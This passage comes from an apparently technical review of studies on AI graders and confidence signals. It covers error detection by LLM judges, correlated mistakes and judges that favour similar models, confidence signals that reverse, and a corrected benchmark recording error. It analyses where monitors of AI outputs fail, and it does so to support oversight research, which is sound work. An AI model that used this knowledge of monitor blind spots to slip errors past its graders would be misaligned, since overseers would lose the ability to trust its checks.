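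This is a realistic worry. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found wrong or defective reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions they examined from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Zhou and colleagues kept only the problems that every model got wrong, but this doesn't remove problems with wrong keys, because they will usually meet that condition. Still, wrong keys could account for a fall from 68% to 17% only if more than half of the selected problems had them, which seems very unlikely.

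In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by having people with mathematical training check every step of each solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the strongest models, wrote solutions to problems from recent mathematics olympiads. The annotators spent more than 500 hours on 200 solutions and judged 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three models at solving the problems, and all three, acting as graders, found its errors the easiest to catch. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' findings. But a stronger model's errors weren't always harder to catch. GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet both models found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch.

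Pandit and colleagues also tested 29 graders. The weaker ones passed nearly every step. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right steps a grader passed and the share of wrong steps it caught, was 86.5% for GPT-5 and 54% for Llama-3.3-70B, where chance is 50%. So a strong enough grader can still catch errors made by strong models. Letting a grader reason for longer also helped, but taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from the same grader made almost no difference, as one would expect if a grader keeps missing the same errors.

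The most encouraging result came when the three models graded their own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, so graders may not need to be as capable as the models they check.

How much comfort to take from this depends on the error rate. If a share s of the steps are right, the share judged correctly is

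$$v = s(1-f) + (1-s)d$$

and subtracting s gives

$$v - s = (1-s)d - sf$$

The first term on the right is the share of steps that are wrong and flagged, and the second is the share that are right and flagged. Verifying therefore scores higher than solving exactly when more than half of the flagged steps are wrong. A grader that passed every step would score v = s, so these models did better than that. But 42% of the steps in *Hard2Verify* were wrong, which makes it fairly easy for most flagged steps to be wrong.

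Version 2 of the coding assistant would fail this test. Even at the original rates of 80% and 5%, the detector judges 94.7% of outputs correctly, while the assistant gets 98% right. The detector would still be useful because it would catch 16 of every 20 errors. The comparison between verifying and solving therefore depends mostly on how common errors are, and it is little help in predicting whether a grader will keep its detection rate on a better model.

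### When the grader makes the same mistake

A grader can also miss an error that it would have made too. Zhou and colleagues noticed that graders tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are grading. A grader that does this will accept a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Suppose a grader also fails half of the questions that the monitored model fails, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. It will then miss 30% of the model's errors. If a better model fails only on questions that the grader fails 90% of the time, the grader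 will miss 54% of its errors at the same rate of agreement.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. They also tested models as judges, using each judge's own answers as the key for marking the other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted mistakes it shared with them. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. The researchers recommend calibrating every pairing of model and judge against known answers.

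Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how alike two models are, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It corrects for the fact that two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. The formula is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. It uses the probabilities that the models assign to every option, so two models that are nearly undecided between the same two options count as similar even if their top choices differ. c_exp is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. If there are four options and each model gives the right one an average probability of 0.8, both are right with probability 0.64 and both pick the same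 wrong option with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.013, so c_exp is 0.653. If the models agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.28. A CAPA of zero means the models agree as often as expected from their accuracy, and a negative value means they agree less often.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without a reference answer. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B to be right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the two models were right 41% and 51% of the time, respectively.

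The marks are the share of answers that a judge accepted, so a high mark can come from missing more errors or from rejecting fewer correct answers. But if the two versions of the test are about equally hard, a judge that accepts 71% of the answers from a model that is right about 41% of the time must be missing many errors. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they showed only a correlation.

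They also compared each of 130 models from a public leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason for this trend.

More recent models show something similar when they act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models choose the better of two replies. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as for different versions of Gemini. The correlation between leading and open-weight models was only 0.07. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For the six leading models, ρ was 0.44, so together they were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. Adding a weaker judge that makes different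 errors might therefore help more than adding another strong one.

Small models also share mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. Wrong answer keys would also make errors look shared, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect keys changed the average shared error by only about 5%.

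### How much depends on the grader

Yeadon and colleagues had three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answer 79 of the physics questions. Physicists and other language models identified errors in 107 of the 237 solutions, with the lead author settling disagreements. Eight graders then looked for errors in all 237 without seeing the reference answers.

| Grader | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
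|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 26% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 0.64 |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 0.90 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has the highest detection rate, but it flags almost everything, so its flags are useless. Qwen2.5-72B, which caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong maths answers in the earlier study, is barely better than chance here. But Claude Fable 5 catches nearly three quarters of the errors with very few false alarms, so errors that are hard for one grader to detect may be much easier for another.

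Two of the graders also marked solutions from their own model family, which gives a small test of whether graders miss more errors in such solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate was 8 percentage points lower on its own solutions than on the others, while Claude Fable 5's was 7 points higher on Claude Opus 4.7's solutions. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 32 to 55 solutions in each comparison, the test could only have detected a difference of about 20 points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference would take roughly four times as many solutions with known errors.

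## Confidence signals that work on one model and reverse on another

A confidence signal can mark correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. Keeping only the answers it rates most trustworthy then leaves more mistakes than picking the same number at random.

### The arithmetic of a reversal

For a yes-or-no flag like the coding assistant's detector, AUROC is (1 + d − f)/2, where d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, so it is below 0.5 exactly when f is greater than d. For example, a detector that flags 5% of a model's wrong outputs and 80% of its correct ones has an AUROC of (1 + 0.05 − 0.80)/2 = 0.125.

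Reading the signal backwards means treating unflagged outputs as suspicious. The detection rate becomes 1 − d, the false-alarm rate becomes 1 − f, and an AUROC of A becomes 1 − A. In this example, the detector would catch 95% of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 20% and an AUROC of 0.875. Someone who knows the signal's direction can therefore learn a lot from a strongly reversed signal but little from a weakly reversed one, because an AUROC of 0.47 only becomes 0.53.

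Only labelled outputs from the new model can show whether the signal still points toward errors or has reversed. If the coding assistant's detector keeps its old rates, it flags 65 of every 1,000 outputs from version 2, including 16 of the 20 errors. But it would also raise 65 alarms if it flagged 65 correct outputs and none of the errors, for an AUROC of 0.47. The company couldn't tell the two cases apart from its logs without checking which outputs were wrong.

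### The DeepSeek-R1 result

The most dramatic reported reversal came from a recording error. In April 2026, Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, reported that selective prediction seemed to pick out mostly wrong answers on one model. Cacioli withdrew the result in November after finding the error.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the test's 524 items, which are divided into six tracks covering different mental skills. After each answer, the model had to choose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct. In the April study of selective prediction, Cacioli combined the two choices into a score: 3 for keep and bet, 2 for keep without betting, 1 for withdraw but bet, and 0 for withdraw without betting.

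Of the 20 models, 14 passed a screen that Cacioli had designed to detect useless confidence signals. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, with an average of 0.62. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had an AUROC of 0.031. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| DeepSeek-R1, as first reported | Wrong | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 71 | 24 | 25.3% |
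| Withdrawn | 6 | 423 | 98.6% |
| All | 77 | 447 | 85.3% |

If a withdrawal counts as a flag, the detection rate is 7.8% (6/77) and the false-alarm rate is 94.6% (423/447), which gives an AUROC of 0.066. Including the bets lowers the AUROC to 0.031. At 10% coverage, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 11.3% (6 of 53 answers correct).

The April study's results already suggested a problem, because a single track produced the whole effect. R1 had an AUROC of 0.504 in one track and 0.000 in another, and the other four tracks had no AUROC. In the track that produced the effect, the model had to choose before answering whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. A correct direct answer earned full credit, a correct answer with a hint earned half, and declining earned a quarter. R1 declined 71 of the 72 items.

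The corrected version of *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that whenever a model declined to answer, the testing software recorded "keep" and "bet" by default, and the grader then marked the item wrong. All 71 wrong answers that R1 seemed to have kept were refusals. Cacioli credits two reviews done with Anthropic's Claude for finding the errors.

The same track also had a grading problem. The grader compared free-text answers with the answer key as strings of characters, so it marked "ln|x| + C" wrong because the key had "ln(x)". Of the 168 errors it recorded across all models, 83 were correct answers by one count and 73 by a stricter recount. The corrected analysis leaves out this track and uses the other 452 items.

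On those items R1 made only six errors and withdrew all of them, and the 24 answers it kept were all correct. But it also withdrew 94.6% of its correct answers, so its withdrawals were useless as a filter. Six errors are too few to tell whether the signal is slightly informative, uninformative or slightly reversed.

R1 may have misread the question. For 37% of its correct answers, it withdrew the answer and also bet that it was right, which makes little sense if "withdraw" means "I no longer stand by this". In the earlier *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli treated this contradiction as a distortion caused by training the model to reason at length. The published data for these tracks don't include R1's actual responses, so outsiders can't check either explanation.

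R1's bets hint at a reversal. It bet on five of its six errors but on only 39% of its correct answers, and combining both replies gives an AUROC of 0.32, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.50. Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about 4% of the time, so one such result isn't surprising across 20 models with two questions each. All of these findings come from one researcher who ran one benchmark once on each model.

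### The validity screen and its split-half test

Cacioli's screen borrows an idea from clinical psychology. Some personality tests include checks for people who answer "true" to everything, and psychologists review these checks before interpreting the other results. The screen applies similar checks to a model's confidence, using the share of wrong answers the model keeps (1 − d), the share of right answers it withdraws (f), and the difference f − d.

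A model fails if it keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdraws at least half of its right ones, or withdraws a larger share of its right answers (f) than of its wrong ones (d). The last condition is a reversal because AUROC, which is (1 − (f − d))/2, falls below 0.5 when f is greater than d. If a result crosses one of these limits but the sample is too small to be sure, the verdict is "indeterminate". The corrected version also passes a model only if the data establish that d is greater than f. Without that rule, a model that kept a random 80% of its answers would have passed about half the time.

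In April, Cacioli tested the screen by splitting the items randomly into halves 1,000 times, screening the models on one half and measuring AUROC on the other. In every split, models that failed the screen had a lower average AUROC than those that passed, with a median gap of 1.77 standard deviations. This agreement between halves was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the 71 mislabelled refusals were spread across both, so each half contained the same mistake. Splitting the data protects against chance patterns, but not against errors in how the data were recorded.

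Using a screen based on f − d to predict AUROC was also circular, because f − d determines AUROC for a yes-or-no signal. The corrected version measures how often a random half of the items gives the same verdict as the full set. The two verdicts matched at least 90% of the time for only 6 of the 20 models.

The table compares the April AUROCs with the corrected figures for eight of the models. The corrected AUROC uses only the keep-or-withdraw replies, so the two columns differ in method as well as in data.

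| Model | AUROC in April | Wrong answers (of 452) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Corrected AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.66 | 47 | 59.6% | 19.3% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.65 | 28 | 39.3% | 12.5% | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 32 | 28.1% | 3.3% | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.48 | 138 | 40.6% | 29.9% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.54 | 22 | 9.1% | 2.8% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0.52 | 27 | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.51 |
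| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.52 | 24 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.03 | 6 | too few errors | 94.6% | too few errors |

In the corrected analysis, 15 models pass, four are indeterminate, and R1 fails because it withdraws nearly all its correct answers. The keep-or-withdraw signal isn't demonstrably reversed on any of them.

### Models that keep nearly everything

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a different problem, which is that its withdrawals are almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. It kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers and 96% of its right ones. Selecting the half of its answers with the highest confidence raises accuracy only from 94.7% to 95.0%, compared with 92.9% to 96.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reversing the signal wouldn't help, because Gemini's replies hardly vary.

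Showing that a model behaves this way also takes a lot of data. Under Cacioli's rules, a model that keeps 96% of its errors must make about 97 errors before the screen can fail it. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate, making that many errors would take about 1,800 questions.

The results for Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, seemed stranger. Its April AUROC was 0.48, slightly below chance, yet its accuracy rose from 60.3% on all items to 81.1% on the most confident tenth. The model's low overall accuracy, which Cacioli gave as the reason, can't explain this rise, because a randomly chosen tenth would also be about 60% correct.

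Ties are a more likely cause. The confidence score has only four values, so many answers share the top one, and the score can't determine which of them to keep. R1's results suggest that tied answers stayed in the order of the data file. Of the 77 R1 answers with the top score, only six were right, and all six were among the 53 that the procedure selected. Gemma's accuracy ranged from 80% on the attention track to 11.5% on the free-text track, so selecting answers in file order could easily have produced a large gain. On the corrected data, 73% of the answers selected for Gemma were right, compared with 69.5% of all its answers, which is a small gain in the expected direction.

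### Asking for a number instead

A model that fails with one way of asking for confidence may do well with another. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.77 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.76. Gemma 3 1B passes the corrected keep-or-withdraw screen, but it was at chance here and rated its confidence at exactly 100 on 96% of the questions.

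Across the 20 models that took both tests, performance on one was essentially unrelated to performance on the other. A validation therefore applies to a particular model and a particular way of asking. If a company replaces its model and rewords the confidence question at the same time, it won't know which change caused a worse result.

The first version of this study contained another recording error, and this one made a good signal look almost useless. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B appeared to have an AUROC of only 0.53 because the software had inserted a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find a number in the response, which happened on 980 of the 1,500 questions. On the 518 usable answers, the AUROC was 0.80.

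The study also directly compares successive versions of the same models, which is rare. AUROC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B, and from 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.80 for Opus 4.5. To find out why, Cacioli looked at the questions that each older model answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70.

Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions its predecessor had confidently gotten wrong. On the rest, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower than its predecessor's, and its confidence on newly wrong answers averaged 91. Opus 4.5 fixed only 35% of its predecessor's confident errors, but its average confidence on those that remained fell from 89 to 81. So AUROC rose for Gemma mainly because it made many fewer of these confident errors, and for Opus partly because it became less confident in the errors it still made. Gemma's improvement may not hold on harder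 questions, where new errors are likely.

### Tasks that turn confidence around

None of the 33 models had a clearly reversed signal on MMLU as a whole. Clearer reversals have appeared on questions designed to tempt models into convincing mistakes. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) gave four small open models 200 questions. Half were ordinary factual questions and half were designed to trigger fabrication, for example by asking about diseases or people that don't exist. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36 on every model.

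Since stated confidence reversed on the same questions for all four models, the choice of questions probably matters more here than the choice of model. A company could validate stated confidence on ordinary questions and then find that it reverses on the same model when users ask about things that don't exist.

Scoring may account for part of this result. A model that correctly declines to describe an invented disease may report low confidence because it has no answer to give. If the scoring counts this as a correct response with low confidence, the AUROC falls. R1's refusals cause a similar problem, because they also add confidence values to the comparison that don't refer to any answer.

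Mason and Anand also measured token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy worked better overall, with an AUROC of 0.76 across the four models. But the signal reversed on citations, because the models produced invented references more fluently than real ones.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence signal whose direction differed between models on the same task. People aged 17, 28 and 45 each wrote a short answer about happiness, and the youngest wrote the most formally. Six models had to match each text to its writer and state their confidence.

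| Model | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.14 |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | −0.27 |

A company that validated stated confidence on Claude Fable 5 for this task and then switched to Grok 4.5 would start sending the better answers to its reviewers. But the evidence for these differences is weak. The table's roughly 2,000 judgements all concern the same three texts. If a model is always most confident about the one text it always gets wrong, repeating the test will produce a negative correlation every time, but a different set of texts might produce a positive one. The matches within a session also depend on each other, since matching one text to the wrong writer forces at least one other mistake. The usual significance tests therefore overstate the certainty.

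Lee also chose the texts because they contradict the stereotype that formal writing comes from older people. A model that relies on this stereotype will be most confident where the stereotype is wrong. Mason and Anand's invented diseases may work similarly, since a plausible name makes a plausible answer easy to write. This would explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence was informative on MMLU but slightly reversed here.

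### Hedging in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and its wording can also serve as a confidence signal. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count hedges, such as "maybe", and checks, such as "let me check", in each piece of reasoning. With h hedges and v checks, their hedge-to-verify ratio is

$$\text{HVR} = \frac{h}{v+1}$$

Reasoning with six hedges and two checks has a ratio of 2. A high ratio suggests the model expressed doubts without resolving them. The researchers tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, and in all 21 combinations a higher ratio indicated a greater chance of error. AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. When the reasoning contained no hedges, 96% of answers were correct.

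This is the best evidence here for a signal that keeps its direction across models, but the researchers rebuilt their word lists for each model. They extracted phrases that appeared in at least nine of 90 samples of the model's reasoning, then used a language-embedding model to sort the phrases into hedges and checks, with cut-offs chosen separately for each model. This required no labelled answers, but a developer who kept the old lists after changing models would be using a method the researchers hadn't tested.

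Even when a model has its own word list, its reasoning may contain too little to count. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning contained no hedges in 53% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash's contained none in only 0.9%, or seven cases, and only four of those answers were correct. Only summaries of the reasoning were available for both models, and Gemini's contained few usable phrases.

The same three researchers later tried the ratio on the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple provides to app developers on its devices. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, report these AUROCs:

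| Signal | Trivia questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Response length | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

In the earlier study, the ratio had an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for reasoning length. On Apple's model, length did better on maths problems, probably because harder problems led to longer responses. Once the researchers accounted for length, the ratio added nothing on either task. It had lost almost all its value but had not reversed. The change of model may not fully explain this loss, because the earlier study used multiple-choice questions and this one used free-form answers.

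In a larger test on factual questions, Apple's model stated an average confidence of 98.8 out of 100, and the AUROC was 0.47 (interval 0.456 to 0.485). The whole interval is below 0.5, which is chance, so the signal is statistically reversed. Inverting the scores would still leave a developer with a signal barely better than chance, but asking the same question five times gives a useful one.

*SELFDOUBT* treats hedging words as signs of unresolved doubt, but *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after a model had settled on its answer as before. These words could still be linked to correctness, since difficult questions could produce more of them throughout the reasoning. But the finding makes the signal look more like a habit of style, which new training could easily change.

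### When a model repeats the same wrong answer

Agreement between samples is more robust in these studies, but its value also depends on the model. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. If a share p of the answers falls into each group of equivalent answers, the entropy is

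$$H = -\sum p \ln p$$

If seven of ten answers mean one thing and three mean another, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero, even if they are wrong.

On trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B but only 0.75 for Google's Gemma 3 4B. Phillips and colleagues trained a probe on each model's activations to predict whether its answer would be correct. The probe did worse than entropy on Llama (0.81 compared with 0.88) but better on Alibaba's Qwen3 4B (0.89 compared with 0.84). A developer who tested both signals on Llama and chose entropy would have the weaker signal after switching to Qwen.

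An AUROC of 0.84 is still good, but it obscures a problem with the lowest-entropy answers, which are the ones trusted most. Many of Qwen's answers had almost exactly zero entropy, including both correct answers and fabrications. Suppose 40% of a model's answers have zero entropy and 12% of those are wrong. Even the strictest threshold accepts all of them, so no threshold can bring the error rate among accepted answers below 12%.

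Phillips and colleagues found such a floor when they tested Mistral's Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. With entropy-based signals alone, they couldn't get the error rate below 15% unless the system declined to answer nearly everything. Adding the probe lowered the floor because it could separate some right answers from wrong ones with the same entropy. These models are small, and the questions had short factual answers, so larger models may behave differently. Each new model also needs its own probe, trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

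## What switching reasoning on does to the same signals

When a signal works on one model and fails on another, it is hard to say why. Gemma and Qwen models, for example, differ in size, training data, how they split text into tokens, and how their developers trained them to answer questions, and any of these differences could be the cause.

Althoubi avoided the problem by comparing a model with itself. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a setting that switches long reasoning on or off without changing the weights. The study tested both modes at two sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters, along with two Olmo-3-Think models, which reason before answering, and two Gemma 3 models, which have no reasoning mode. Each of these eight configurations answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 answers. The problems came from three sets of competition maths (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice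 tests (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro). A program marked an answer right only if it matched the key.

Qwen3-8B still worked through problems with reasoning switched off, writing about 1,700 tokens per problem, compared with about 7,100 with reasoning on. Both modes use weights that Alibaba had trained to reason, so comparing them can show the effect of the reasoning mode but not of that training.

### Wrong answers that coincide

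Agreement between repeated answers reveals errors only if the wrong answers tend to differ from each other. Althoubi measured this with a collision index, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and n_a of them are the particular wrong answer a, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it wrong six times. Four of the wrong answers are 12, one is 15 and one is 20. The index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4, since an answer that occurs only once adds nothing. The index would be 1 if all six were 12 and 0 if all six were different.

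These are the averages over all problems with at least two wrong answers:

| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of ten rises by chance alone would be about one in a thousand. They aren't fully independent, because the models of both sizes answered the same problems and belong to the same family.

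Reasoning also changes which problems the average includes. Qwen3-8B got at least two answers wrong on 117 MATH-500 problems with reasoning off, but on only 25 with it on, and those 25 are probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The index rose in all nine comparisons that still had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. Only three of the nine rises have a 95% interval that excludes zero, so the evidence is mainly that all nine changes were in the same direction.

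Wrong answer keys could account for part of the rise if reasoning helps the model find the same true answer every time. The matched comparison at 8B had only 21 MATH-500 problems left. If two of them had wrong keys, and reasoning raised the index on those two from 0.4 to 1, the average would rise by 0.057, which is most of the measured 0.084. This explanation is less likely for GPQA-Diamond, where about a fifth or more of the 94 matched problems would need to have wrong keys.

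### What happens to agreement as a signal

If a model's wrong answers become more alike, agreement should get worse at revealing them. The AUROC for agreement did fall at both sizes:

| Model and problems | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| 8B, other four benchmarks | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| 32B, other four benchmarks | 0.893 | 0.830 |

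Agreement is still a good signal with reasoning on, and the evidence that it gets worse is not very strong. It was better with reasoning off on only three of the five benchmarks, and Althoubi found no benchmark where the intervals showed a clear advantage for reasoning off.

On GPQA-Diamond, the AUROC of agreement hardly changed at 8B (0.735 with reasoning off and 0.742 with it on), while on MMLU-Pro it fell from 0.852 to 0.723. The collision index rose by similar amounts on both tests. AUROC also depends on how often the right answers agree, so if reasoning makes both right and wrong answers more consistent, the ranking can stay the same.

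Pooling may exaggerate the fall on the other four benchmarks. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B got 19% of AIME answers and 76% of MMLU-Pro answers right, so a signal could flag many errors just by differing between the two benchmarks. With reasoning on, it got 72% and 83% right, so that difference would help much less.

Developers also use agreement to choose an answer by majority vote. With reasoning on, wrong answers are more likely to coincide and win the vote, but fewer problems have mostly wrong answers. Across the ten comparisons, the average share of problems with fewer than half the answers right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that scored highly on other confidence signals. None of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correcting for the number of tests, mainly because the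 weights changed the winning answer only 1.5% of the time.

### Errors repeated in every sample

The extreme case is a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and drew 15 more answers with some randomness. If the first answer was wrong and all the others meant the same thing, the error was self-consistent. Their models weren't reasoning models, but they tested several kinds of signal. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions:

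| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.461 | 0.882 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.633 | 0.819 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.625 | 0.763 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.792 | 0.925 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.866 | 0.941 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If every self-consistent error has zero entropy, and so does a share z of right answers, then each error ties with that share and has lower entropy than the rest. The AUROC is therefore z/2, or 0.46 when z is 92%.

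The drop for the other signals is more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't require it. Even a probe detects these errors less reliably than others, although it still does much better than entropy. Adding a second model's activations helps, probably because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

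Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors of other kinds. The larger share of self-consistent errors would by itself reduce the overall AUROC. With the figures for semantic entropy above, the AUROC is about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors are self-consistent and 0.67 if half are.

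### Does answer log-probability reverse?

Althoubi claims that one signal, answer log-probability, changes direction when reasoning is switched on. Answer log-probability is token-level confidence on a logarithmic scale, measured only on the final answer.

A linear model was fitted to predict correctness from six signals: a probe, token entropy, answer log-probability, response length, agreement and a count of hedging words. At 8B, the weight on log-probability changed from +0.129 with reasoning off to −0.176 with it on. At 32B, the weight was negative in both modes, at −0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on. It was also negative for both Olmo models and positive for both Gemma models.

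But a negative weight in a combination doesn't mean that the signal, used alone, points the wrong way. The weight measures what log-probability adds once the other five signals are known. A simpler case with two signals shows how its sign can change. Let c₁ be the correlation between agreement and correctness, c₂ the correlation between log-probability and correctness, and r the correlation between the two signals. In an ordinary linear regression on standardised signals, the weight on log-probability is

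$$b_2 = \frac{c_2 - r\,c_1}{1-r^2}$$

Suppose c₁ is 0.6 and c₂ is 0.3. If r, the overlap between the two signals, is 0.4, the weight is +0.07. If r rises to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the weight becomes −0.09, even though higher log-probability still goes with right answers exactly as much as before.

This could easily happen when reasoning is switched on, because the other weights changed a lot too. At 8B, the weight on agreement fell from 1.94 to 1.02, and the probe's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.78. Althoubi fitted the combination once per model and gives no intervals for the weights, so the change of sign could also be noise.

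The appendix reports only how much the AUROC of answer log-probability changes between benchmarks, not the AUROC itself, which would settle the matter. The closest single signal with a published AUROC is the entropy of the answer tokens. When reasoning was switched on, its average AUROC over the five benchmarks went from 0.580 to 0.542 at 8B and from 0.517 to 0.521 at 32B. The signal was weak in both modes and did not reverse.

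Like stated confidence, this entropy signal can reverse when only the questions change. For the larger Olmo model, the signal's AUROC was 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME.

Althoubi suggests that long reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it down, so the final probability shows how firmly the reasoning settled on that answer rather than how likely it is to be right. This is plausible, though the model also works through problems with reasoning off, only more briefly. *CALIBER* (2026) similarly distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates whether its particular answer is right. Moving the confidence question from before the reasoning to after it therefore changes what a developer measures.

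The evidence of a reversal is better in a smaller model. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3-4B and tested how well several signals detected a mistake that the researchers had planted earlier in the model's working. The highest token entropy in the response had an AUROC of 0.500 with reasoning off and 0.308 with it on, so the planted mistakes made the model look less uncertain when it was reasoning. A probe on the activations had an AUROC of about 0.99 in both modes.

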